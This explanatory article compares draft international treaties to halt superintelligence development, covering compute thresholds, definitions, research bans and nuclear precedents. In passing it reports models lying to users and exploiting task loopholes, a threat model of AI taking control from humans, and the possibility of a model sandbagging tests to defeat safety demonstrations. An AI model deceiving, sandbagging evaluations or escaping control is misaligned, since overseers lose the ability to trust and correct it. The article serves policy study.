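# Draft Treaties to Halt or Prohibit the Development of Superintelligence

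## What the draft treaties are and where they came from

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though many AI companies have made it their stated goal. A small number of researchers and campaigners, working as individuals or in private groups, have written treaties, or detailed plans for treaties, under which states would forbid its development and check one another's compliance. The six main texts appeared between 2023 and November 2025. As of December 2026, governments had not negotiated any of them, and none had legal force.

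### Why some researchers want a halt

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote two of the texts and has set out the case in full. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) begins with how companies make modern AI. An automated process called training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, the model's weights, until the output is good, so engineers do not write the system's behaviour line by line. No one can inspect the weights to find out how the system would act in a new situation, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Developers have not managed to stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. On this view, a system built the same way but able to outthink its makers could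 permanently take control from humans. Extinction might follow because the system acted to prevent humans from building a competitor, or because its goals did not include human survival.

MIRI regards catastrophe as the most likely outcome, but Scher and colleagues base their argument for a treaty on only a 10% chance of extinction, which they think no government should accept. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These answers are better evidence of how worried researchers are than of how likely such an outcome is, since nobody has a track record in forecasting it.

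Sceptics think the worry is premature. A 2024 essay in Time that launched one of the treaty proposals quotes Yann LeCun, then AI chief at Meta, likening the debate to “worrying about turbojet safety in 1920.” The drafters answer that a ban has to come early to work at all. Scher and colleagues point out that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to police its use as well as the training of new ones, which would take more invasive controls.

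One country could not bring about a halt alone, because its rivals would carry on. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) add in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that even checking compliance takes several governments, because the supply chain for AI hardware crosses borders. MIRI's team concedes that under a joint halt the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets.

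### How to read a threshold clause

A treaty that merely forbade superintelligence would be hard to apply, because nobody knows beforehand how close a given project is to producing it. Most drafts therefore regulate the amount of arithmetic used in training, which inspectors can count. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are so large that drafters write them as powers of ten. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses a 1 followed by 24 zeros of these operations, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses ten times as many.

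For scale, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip, can perform 990 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. At that rate, one H100 would need about 128 years to train the model. Two thousand H100s running at half their rated speed would need about 47 days.

Treaty clauses use both FLOP, which measures the total computation in a run, and FLOP per second, which measures the speed of the machine. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a developer must report a run, get approval for it or abandon it. MIRI adds a limit on hardware, measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Together, the limits mean that a forbidden run would take impractically long on any machine small enough to escape monitoring.

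The clauses also distinguish between training, which builds a model; post-training, which modifies a finished one; and inference, which means running a model to get output. A reader has to check which of these stages a threshold covers, and Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about which should count.

The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so Scholefield and colleagues treat a threshold as an “initial filter” that picks out the systems worth examining. But this link is based on observation, and it changes over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three every year, so a fixed threshold would let through increasingly capable models.

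The measure is attractive because it depends on hardware that few companies can make, and hardware is far easier to track than software. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia's H100 chip has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the drafters think they can supervise data centres and leave most home computers alone.

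### The nuclear precedent

MIRI modelled its preamble and opening article on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the NPT, the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may hold nuclear weapons, but they undertake not to transfer them or help others make them. All other members promise never to acquire any. In return, they receive access to peaceful nuclear technology and a pledge of negotiations towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which predates the treaty by more than a decade, check that nuclear material in these countries stays in peaceful use. The agency settles the details of these inspections, known as safeguards, with each country separately.

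The NPT's members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties and credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, then left and built them too. The MIRI team argues that even one such failure would be too many for a ban on superintelligence.

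### Treaty texts and blueprints

A treaty text is a set of articles that states could sign and ratify. It defines its terms, places duties on the parties and provides for joining and leaving. A blueprint describes what a treaty should achieve and leaves the drafting to others. Three of the six documents are treaty texts: the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence of 2023 and MIRI's two drafts of 2025. The other three are blueprints, which vary in detail. If a blueprint has no rule on voting or withdrawal, readers cannot infer what rule it would have contained as a full treaty. Appeals are less detailed than blueprints. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty*, for example, asks governments to ratify an agreement and describes each core component in a sentence.

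Some specialists would choose another legal form. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas for a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad aims and later work out specific duties in protocols. The 1994 United Nations climate convention works this way. Other researchers doubt that states will ratify any AI treaty soon and prefer voluntary standards and codes of conduct, whereas all six texts aim at a binding agreement.

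Tolga Bilge proposed the first draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), in 2023. It is a blueprint in the style of a multilateral treaty (one between more than two states) and would establish an international commission for AI safety.

In November of that year Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil published the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence (the 2023 Prohibition Treaty). It has only fourteen articles, but they include the formal provisions of a United Nations treaty: rules for ratification, the Secretary-General as depositary (the official who receives states' notices) and equally authentic versions in six languages. Wasil presented it online in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* and invited others to strengthen the draft and describe its limits on computation in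 more detail.

Miotti and Bilge then worked together on *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, which Miotti, Kasten and Bilge (2024) announced on 7 October 2024. James Newport was a fourth author of the full document. The plan covers policy in three phases, and a treaty is only part of it. *A Narrow Path* seeks a response to the risk of extinction that “actually solves the problem for at least 20 years.” It sets out the conditions that such a response must meet and policies to enforce them, but it does not put the whole plan into treaty articles.

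A month later the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a less drastic treaty in an essay in *Time*. The group acknowledged that many people found an immediate global pause politically unpalatable, and that AI could still do a lot of good. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty (the Conditional Treaty), states would agree in advance to halt unsafe training once AI systems came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced systems, would decide when that had happened. The idea grew out of "if-then commitments", which the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in the journal *Science* earlier in 2024.

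Neither the essay nor its longer version contains treaty language. The longer version, a paper with Scholefield as first author, appeared on 18 March 2025, and Otto Barten of the Observatory announced it in *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Most of the paper's 34 pages review other people's proposals, and the Conditional Treaty itself is a bulleted list of recommendations near the end.

According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the institute's technical governance team wrote a treaty because many people, including members of both houses of the US Congress, had asked what legislation would help. Aaron Scher, a member of the team, presented the work in progress in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* MIRI posted the text as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's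 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which was published in September 2025 and argues that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction. The annotations explain the draft's main choices and trace precedents in older treaties.

On 18 November 2025 MIRI released a reworked version, usually called the MIRI draft here, with fifteen annotated articles in a report of more than fifty pages. Much of the wording carries over from the September version, but the "treaty" has become an "agreement", and in Article I the promise that each party "shall not develop" superintelligence now reads "does not develop". The larger change is that a coalition led by the United States and China replaces the new international agency of the book draft. In the plain-language summary of May 2026, MIRI describes the result as a bilateral agreement that other nations would join later. *An International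 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), a sixteen-page version, appeared on 15 July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

| Text | Authors | Published | Form and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAISC | Tolga Bilge | 2023 | Blueprint in treaty style |
| 2023 Prohibition Treaty | Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | November 2023 | Treaty text, 14 articles |
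| *A Narrow Path* | Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport, for ControlAI | October 2024 | Policy blueprint, at least 78 pages |
| Conditional Treaty | Existential Risk Observatory; paper by Scholefield and colleagues | Essay November 2024, paper March 2025 | Blueprint: a short essay and a 34-page paper |
| Book draft | MIRI technical governance team | September 2025 | Annotated treaty text |
| MIRI draft | Scher and colleagues | November 2025; summary May 2026; proceedings July 2026 | Annotated treaty text, 15 articles, in a report of over 50 pages |

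“We are not policymakers,” MIRI wrote above the book draft, adding that the drafters were not well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues expect real negotiators to rewrite the text and probably to divide it among several agreements. Governments split up the rules on nuclear weapons in this way. One instrument created the IAEA, the NPT dealt with the spread of weapons, and later treaties between Washington and Moscow limited arsenals.

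Scher and colleagues also call the thresholds and other quantities their best guesses, which "should still be treated only as guesses". They include these figures in the articles to make the proposal feel concrete, but many would need further study before anyone signed. Other details are left to annexes that nobody has written. For instance, the definition of an AI chip includes a bracketed note that an annex would have to make it more precise.

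## What the texts forbid and how they define superintelligence

A treaty that only banned superintelligence would give inspectors very little to check, because nobody can tell beforehand whether a project will produce one. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to restrict AI systems according to their abilities, but no one can confidently predict those before training. Miotti discusses the same problem in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

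Tests on a finished model are of limited help. Scholefield and colleagues describe such evaluations as an immature science. Rewording a prompt can change a model's score significantly, and testers cannot anticipate every dangerous ability. Britain's AI Security Institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Results are also hard to interpret. Righetti, a researcher whose argument they summarise, points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may still be harmless. Answering questions about biology does not show that a model could help a novice build a weapon. Superintelligence is harder still to test, because there might be no conclusive result until a disaster happens.

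The draft treaties restrict things that can be observed before superintelligence exists. The MIRI draft forbids large training runs and certain kinds of research. ControlAI's proposal would outlaw particular abilities, such as improving other AI systems. The 2023 Prohibition Treaty combines a cap on computation with a flat ban. Under the Conditional Treaty, no model is illegal unless a government institute first finds a danger.

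### How each text defines superintelligence

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* defines superintelligence as AI that “exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains”, potentially including social skills, strategic planning, scientific research and AI development. The treaty also covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, which performs as well as people “at a wide variety of intellectual tasks”. Neither definition specifies a test, a score or a body to decide whether a system qualifies. Exceeding human performance in most domains is a much lower threshold than exceeding it in all of them. The threshold for AGI is also low, and the leading models of 2026 arguably meet it already.

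ControlAI has defined superintelligence in more than one way. Its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, would forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence “in general tasks.” *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a ControlAI campaign document that builds on *A Narrow Path*, defines superintelligence as systems “more intelligent than all of humanity combined.” A machine could outperform every individual expert and still not meet the second definition, so a legislature would have to choose between them.

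Article II of the MIRI draft defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that it “could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity”. This excludes a program that is superhuman only at chess. An AI that could destroy humanity is illegal whatever its goals, even if it would never harm anyone. Scher and colleagues wrote the rest of the draft so that inspectors would never have to apply this definition to a real system, which would be impossible.

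The Conditional Treaty does not define superintelligence, and its recommendations, which concern general-purpose AI above a compute threshold, do not mention it. The safety institutes would instead judge whether a model poses an unacceptable risk through loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use. Scholefield and colleagues do not say what level of risk is unacceptable, but they would let the institutes ask developers to prove that risks stay below quantified levels.

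### The MIRI draft's ban and its presumption clause

Under Article I of the MIRI draft, parties may not “develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy” superintelligence, and they must prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. Because no one knows how much more progress would produce a superintelligence, parties also may not engage in or permit activities that “materially advance toward ASI”. MIRI explains this broader ban by comparing it with the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people but does not stop them from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. MIRI wants to rule out accidents as well, because it might be impossible to undo the first one.

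On its own, "materially advance" is nearly as vague as "superintelligence", but the draft narrows it through its other articles. Article II creates a category of "dangerous AI activities", which covers the early steps towards a superintelligence as well as the last one. Articles IV to IX specify these activities, which include training above the limits, keeping large clusters of chips outside monitored sites, and doing restricted research. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agreement's technical agency, may extend the list.

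Under the presumption clause, also in Article II, a project that breaks the training limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation from the CTB “shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence.” An accusing state would have to show only that the run broke the limits and that the CTB had not approved it, not what the developers intended or what their model could do. The accused state could not defend itself by saying it was only building a translation system. Inspectors can check compliance with the limits largely by arithmetic, whereas they could not test the developers' intent. The clause also matters for enforcement, because Article XII permits force, as a last resort, against activities “aimed at” superintelligence.

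The presumption would apply equally to a secret weapons laboratory and to a group of hospitals that exceeded the limit on a medical model, unless the hospitals had obtained permission first. A state can explain itself through a separate dispute process, but the clause contains no procedure for rebutting the presumption. The clause also refers only to the limits in Article IV, which concern training. A team that discovered a far more efficient training method on a few ordinary machines might break the agreement's research rules, but the presumption would not apply to it.

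### The ban on research

Those rules are in Article VIII, which restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its abilities or cut the computation it needs
- methods for spreading training across sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits
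- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chips are on the list because an efficient chip draws less power, so a data centre full of them would be easier to hide. Monitoring also depends on there being only a few factories that can make advanced chips.

The CTB's Research Controls division would classify all restricted research as either Controlled or Banned. States would have to monitor Controlled research and open it to the division's review. They could not carry out, fund, host, teach or publish Banned research, supply chips for it, or allow anyone in their jurisdiction to carry it out. Scher and colleagues made this list of prohibitions long because a company in one country may employ someone in a second who operates chips in a third. The draft does not assign any of the four kinds of research to either class, so a chip designer could not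 tell from it whether her work would become illegal or only supervised.

The restrictions may also extend beyond machine learning, the approach behind today's systems. The drafters say the agreement might cover brain-inspired AI, connectomics (mapping the brain's wiring), genetic algorithms and symbolic AI if these fields began to look like routes to superintelligence. They fear that banning only machine learning would encourage researchers to look for a substitute.

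They want research restricted because a model's abilities depend on both computation and algorithms, so limiting computation alone would still allow progress through better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at their usual pace, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the team thinks would be wrong and might be impossible. A sudden improvement could also arrive with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone brought roughly two years' worth of progress. A different approach to AI might need so little computation that limits on chips would barely affect it. As evidence that better algorithms exist, they note that today's models need far more data to learn from than a person does. A commenter on the online announcement of *A Narrow Path*, who had written a rival plan, thought the main weakness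 of *A Narrow Path* was that regulators who watch large data centres cannot easily stop algorithms from improving.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research “controversial and normally a bad idea.” One objection is that banning publication and teaching is censorship and violates free inquiry, in a field where much of the knowledge is already privately held or in print. They reply that their claim is descriptive, in that anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence has to stop the research that leads to it, however unwelcome that is.

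They also offer precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons and nuclear fuel secret from the moment anyone produced it, inside or outside government, until a commission released it. This is known as the "born secret" doctrine. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

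Neither precedent does much to answer the objection. American courts have never settled whether the born-secret rule is compatible with freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The biologists at Asilomar voluntarily accepted limits on particular experiments, while Article VIII is compulsory and lets an agency change what is restricted. Cryptography, which Scher and colleagues also cite, is a closer parallel, since the knowledge was mathematical and private companies wanted it. But Washington's arms-export rules held back commercial cryptography only until 1996, and MIRI's proposed halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues themselves say that precedents show only that such measures are feasible, not that they work.

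The other objection is that the restrictions cover too much. The draft's definition of AI, adapted from a US Senate bill on whistleblowers, is “possibly too broad”, and the notes call for refining it to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. The drafters hope that the research ban will do negligible damage outside AI. This seems inconsistent with the item on chip manufacturing because, as they acknowledge elsewhere, some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips. Article VIII also does not expressly exempt research on AI safety. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable, so the ban could cover some safety research, even though the drafters expect the halt to last until safety research has succeeded. Research Controls could allow such work, but researchers would need its approval.

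The team suggests that governments could start by concentrating on funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

### Exemptions for narrow AI

Narrow AI means systems built for one kind of task. Under Article VIII of the MIRI draft, research on a particular application is “permitted and encouraged” as long as it “does not advance general cognitive capabilities”. The examples include drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The condition may be hard to apply because a medical assistant, for example, may well be a general-purpose language model with extra training, and work that improves the assistant can also improve the general-purpose model.

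The exemption for training is more limited. Under Article IV, the CTB may make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and anything else its Director-General considers safe, and these runs may exceed the general limit under supervision. Without such an exception, training a very large medical model is prohibited, just as training a very large chatbot is. Existing general-purpose models may stay in use because Article IV restricts training, and the drafters consider it infeasible to stop people from running models whose weights are already public.

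The 2023 Prohibition Treaty is much stricter on this point. It requires its parties to prohibit the “development, deployment, transfer, possession and use” of any system above the cap, civilian or military. Article II makes no exception for narrow systems or existing models. Taken literally, it would oblige states to outlaw large open models that people have already downloaded. Miotti and Wasil may not have intended this, but a treaty lawyer would have to address it.

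ControlAI also wants narrow systems, which it calls "tool" AI, to remain available for purposes from cancer research to national security. Anyone who built an application on a licensed model would have to declare its purpose and the sector that would use it.

### Banning the precursors

*A Narrow Path* would prohibit abilities and practices that come before superintelligence. ControlAI's submission to the White House lists four prohibitions. AI may not surpass human intelligence in general tasks. It may not be "unbounded", so a developer needs a robust safety case, a reasoned argument that the system will remain predictable and controllable. It may not break out of its designated environment or enter outside systems, even with permission, if the regulator considers the extent unsafe. It also may not improve or develop other AI systems. The prohibitions apply to models of any size, including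 those too small to need a licence.

Only the first of these bans an outcome. The others ban precursors to it, which a regulator can catch while there is still time to act. Engineers can see that a system has entered an outside network or written the training code for its successor, even though nobody can see that it is about to become superintelligent. But precursors also have ordinary uses. For example, the ability to break into a network helps a defender find the weak point before a criminal does. A list drawn up in advance may also omit the ability that turns out to matter.

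ControlAI later named automated AI research and hacking as examples of precursors. Before running a system, a company would have to demonstrate that the system would not use a forbidden ability. *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), an entry in an Apart Research sprint to find faults in *A Narrow Path*, points out that a model could invalidate this demonstration by sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

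As soon as *A Narrow Path* appeared online, one commenter objected that its rule against AI improving AI added little protection, and that any version strong enough to be useful would be too unpopular to implement. The drafters answered that the rule applied only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than code that people wrote, so most harmless software would be exempt. But ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems are found systems, as was pointed out in the same exchange. Both sides have a point, because the rule would exempt most of the world's software, which people wrote by hand, but cover the AI that people most want to use. It would stop a company from using its best model to write code for the next one, which AI companies now do routinely.

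### What the other texts forbid outright

Article II of the 2023 Prohibition Treaty commits states to prohibit human-level AI, superintelligence and “other forms of highly dangerous” systems, but it does not list their precursors. The ban on human-level AI goes further than the MIRI draft, which aims to stop progress before AGI but prohibits only superintelligence by name. The treaty defines dangerous systems to include any that pose severe risks to global or national security, but it does not define “highly dangerous”. It also lacks a presumption connecting the ban to the compute cap, so in practice states would rely mainly on the cap. Although Article I defines “algorithmic improvement”, no article restricts it. Researchers could keep reducing the compute needed for training, and states would respond by reviewing the cap.

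The Conditional Treaty requires developers above the threshold to submit to audits, and states pause a model only after a finding against it. The treaty does not forbid any kind of model or research in advance. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply these rules to military as well as civilian models. They make no exception for an international laboratory, whereas Bilge's TAISC would let a joint laboratory build models above the limit that applies to everyone else, up to a second limit that nobody could cross.

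### A model that can do AI research

A ban on superintelligence ought to cover a model that can do the work of a good AI researcher, even if a company trained it within the compute limits. Scher and colleagues think that AI systems doing this work might produce a substantially superhuman successor within months or a few years. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) calls the significant automation of AI research a “live possibility” and adds that researchers, governments and leading companies have acknowledged the risk.

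The Conditional Treaty would probably miss the model, because audits begin at the threshold and the institutes have no occasion to make a finding without one. They could avoid this by adding other measures to the threshold, as Scholefield and colleagues allow, but they would have to do so before the model appeared. Even then, the remedy is a pause in development, and the recommendations do not mention a finished model already in use.

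It is unclear whether the 2023 Prohibition Treaty would forbid a model that excels only at AI research. Such a model is too specialised to count as AGI or superintelligence. One government could still call it highly dangerous and another could disagree, and the treaty has no agency to settle the dispute until its parties negotiate one.

ControlAI has the clearest rule, which bars AI of any size from improving or developing other AI. It is less clear whether a system would break the rule by having this ability or only by using it. ControlAI lists the rule under prohibited capabilities but words it as a ban on conduct, and its campaign plan requires proof only that a system will not use a capability it has. A company might therefore be able to keep a model that can develop other AI by showing that the model would refuse to do so.

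The MIRI draft could allow the model but prohibit its most obvious use, AI research. The model is not a superintelligence unless it could destroy humanity, and the presumption does not apply because the run stayed within the limits. If the run was large enough to need approval, inspectors could have refused it, and the CTB could have paused it if it saw worrying abilities. Reviewers might also check the training data for signs that the company was preparing the model to automate AI research. Smaller runs need no approval. But once the company used the model to develop better training methods, that work could be restricted research, and Article VIII does not distinguish between human and artificial researchers.

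The offence would be hard to detect, because inspectors can tell whether chips are training a new model far more easily than they can tell what an existing model is working on. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence in this way, but by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. To avoid the problem, the drafts would stop development earlier, with training limits too low to produce a model capable of such research.

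## How much computing power the texts allow

Whether a training limit can prevent such a model depends on where it is set, and the limits in these texts differ by a factor of a thousand. The MIRI draft and the 2023 Prohibition Treaty both ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, lists a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP under Miotti's name, but that figure does not match his 2023 treaty and appears to come from *A Narrow Path*. Bilge's TAISC, as Scholefield and colleagues report, would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and cap that laboratory's training at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Conditional Treaty includes a threshold but does not specify its value.

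Two sets of numbers from outside the six texts are useful for comparison. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes limits on how fast AI may run as well as on the total computation behind it. The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model above that threshold “shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities”, according to Article 51 as quoted in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025).

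| Text | Ban on training above | Lower threshold and its effect | Limits on machines or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP; for post-training, 10²³ | 10²² FLOP: developers need approval | Above 16 H100-equivalents: declaration and monitoring |
| 2023 Prohibition Treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP (Moratorium Threshold) | 10²¹ FLOP (Danger Threshold): developers and users must show safeguards | Duty to report large concentrations of chips, without a number |
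| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP: licence or monitoring | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second; licence or monitoring above 10¹⁷ |
| Conditional Treaty | None | AI safety institutes choose the number; audits above it | No number |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP: reporting | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second; reporting above 10¹⁸ |
| EU AI Act | None | 10²⁵ FLOP: presumption of high-impact capabilities | No number |

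An H100 chip is rated at 990 trillion operations per second, so 10¹⁷ FLOP per second requires about 100 chips and 10²⁰ requires about 100,000. MIRI's threshold of 16 chips is therefore about a sixth of the number needed to reach the lowest speed in *A Narrow Path*. In ControlAI's plan, the ban on speed would matter more than the ban on total computation, because a machine running at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second needs just over three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, far longer than an ordinary training run. At Aguirre's maximum speed, the same computation would take 116 days.

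Crossing the lower threshold has very different consequences in different texts. Under the MIRI draft, a state must report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts and open all the training code and data to inspectors. The inspectors must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. The 2023 Prohibition Treaty has lighter requirements, such as risk assessments, information security and outside audits, but they apply to users as well as developers of systems above 10²¹ FLOP. Google's Gemma-7B, a small open model, took 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP according to *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which is 250 times the treaty's Danger Threshold. A shop that used it to answer customers' emails would have to show that it was following the safeguards.

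Existing laws set higher thresholds and do not ban models that exceed them. The EU requires providers of models above 10²⁵ operations to evaluate them and address their risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required companies to notify the government about models above 10²⁶ operations, and California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. MIRI's ban begins at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's.

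Scholefield and colleagues leave the Conditional Treaty's compute threshold to the AI safety institutes, which would also decide how to calculate it and could add other measures. They call finding the right level a research priority. A threshold set in 2025 might well have been wrong by the time anyone signed, but without one, a government deciding whether to join would not know how many of its companies the treaty would cover.

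### What counts towards a limit

A limit in FLOP also needs a rule for counting operations. The 2023 Prohibition Treaty counts “single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations”. AI chips run faster on numbers stored in 16 or 8 bits, and developers now do most of their training in these shorter formats. Read literally, the treaty would count almost none of the operations in such training. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would calculate one total by converting the work into 16-bit operations and another by counting every operation in whatever format the developer used, then take the higher. Switching to a shorter format would therefore not lower a developer's count. Biden's order avoided the difficulty by referring simply to operations.

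Deciding which computations belong to a model is harder. In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes counting everything that could have changed the model's output. Fine-tuning adds to the original model's total. If a small model learns from a large one's answers, a technique called distillation, the large model's training counts too. So does any computation used to prepare the data. Trial models that people looked at and threw away do not count.

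The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The definition does not mention the computation that another model uses to write the training data. A developer might therefore have an old, very large model teach a new one, and count only the new one's training. This omission affects the counting of computation more than the scheme as a whole, because inspectors would see the data if the run exceeded 10²² FLOP and could refuse permission. The definitions also leave open whether successive runs on the same model count as one.

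### Why MIRI's cap lies below existing models

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The MIRI draft would ban training runs of this size. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. In a separate note on the thresholds, MIRI estimates that a run at the cap costs around a million dollars, which is little for an AI company.

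The team put the cap below these models, which it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense, because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. "Scaling laws" let developers predict from small experiments how well a larger model will guess the next piece of text. But that score means little until someone connects it to results on tests, and those results to real work. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both were improving quickly.

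MIRI was also cautious because AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and because OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the danger was already close, a cap at the level of the best models would leave no margin. MIRI compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog, when the driver should brake hard because the distance is unknown.

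MIRI accepts that too low a cap would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same trade-off. It treats 10²⁶ as above the frontier, where new abilities are hard to predict, and 10²⁵ as the frontier itself, where models may already be dangerous. A threshold of 10²⁴ is the most cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily.

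Even a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might be too high. MIRI calls this number a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence within it using the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. The monitored level involves a second gamble, that 10²² FLOP would not be enough even with better methods discovered in secret. No experiment supports either belief, though models trained at this scale have so far caused no catastrophe.

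Aguirre set his much higher cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, to prevent a runaway to superintelligence while affecting only a few large companies. When he wrote, no one had used that much computation to train a model. He concedes that a limit on computation is unlikely to prevent dangerous human-level AI unless the limit is quite low, and he would manage such systems through licences and strict legal liability for harm. MIRI wants to stop before human-level AI and does not trust regulators to judge which advanced systems are safe, so it relies more heavily on the cap and needs a lower one.

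Scher and colleagues point out that states have accepted numerical caps before, including some below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. These treaties are good evidence that governments can accept a numerical cap, but they are weaker support for this particular cap, because FLOPs do not measure what a model can do, whereas kilotons directly measure the force of an explosion.

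A reader of MIRI's note warned that officials might dismiss a threshold of 10²⁴ as far outside normal politics, given the European and Californian thresholds. The reader also thought legislators had chosen those thresholds for political feasibility rather than on the basis of safety analysis. MIRI agreed and replied that its note had focused on the safety analysis.

### Objections to counting computation

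Some critics accept compute thresholds but would not use them for a ban. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a model's abilities are an imperfect guide to its risk and that training compute is an even less direct one. It recommends that regulators use compute to pick out models for closer examination, not to settle high-stakes decisions directly. The Conditional Treaty follows this advice, but the MIRI draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, regardless of what the resulting model is like, unless the CTB has granted an exception.

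MIRI responds that tests come too late, because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also advocates a pause and favors computation as a measure because authorities can act on it early. This is a strong reason to have some limit that applies before training, but it does not show whether that limit should be 10²⁴ or 10²⁷.

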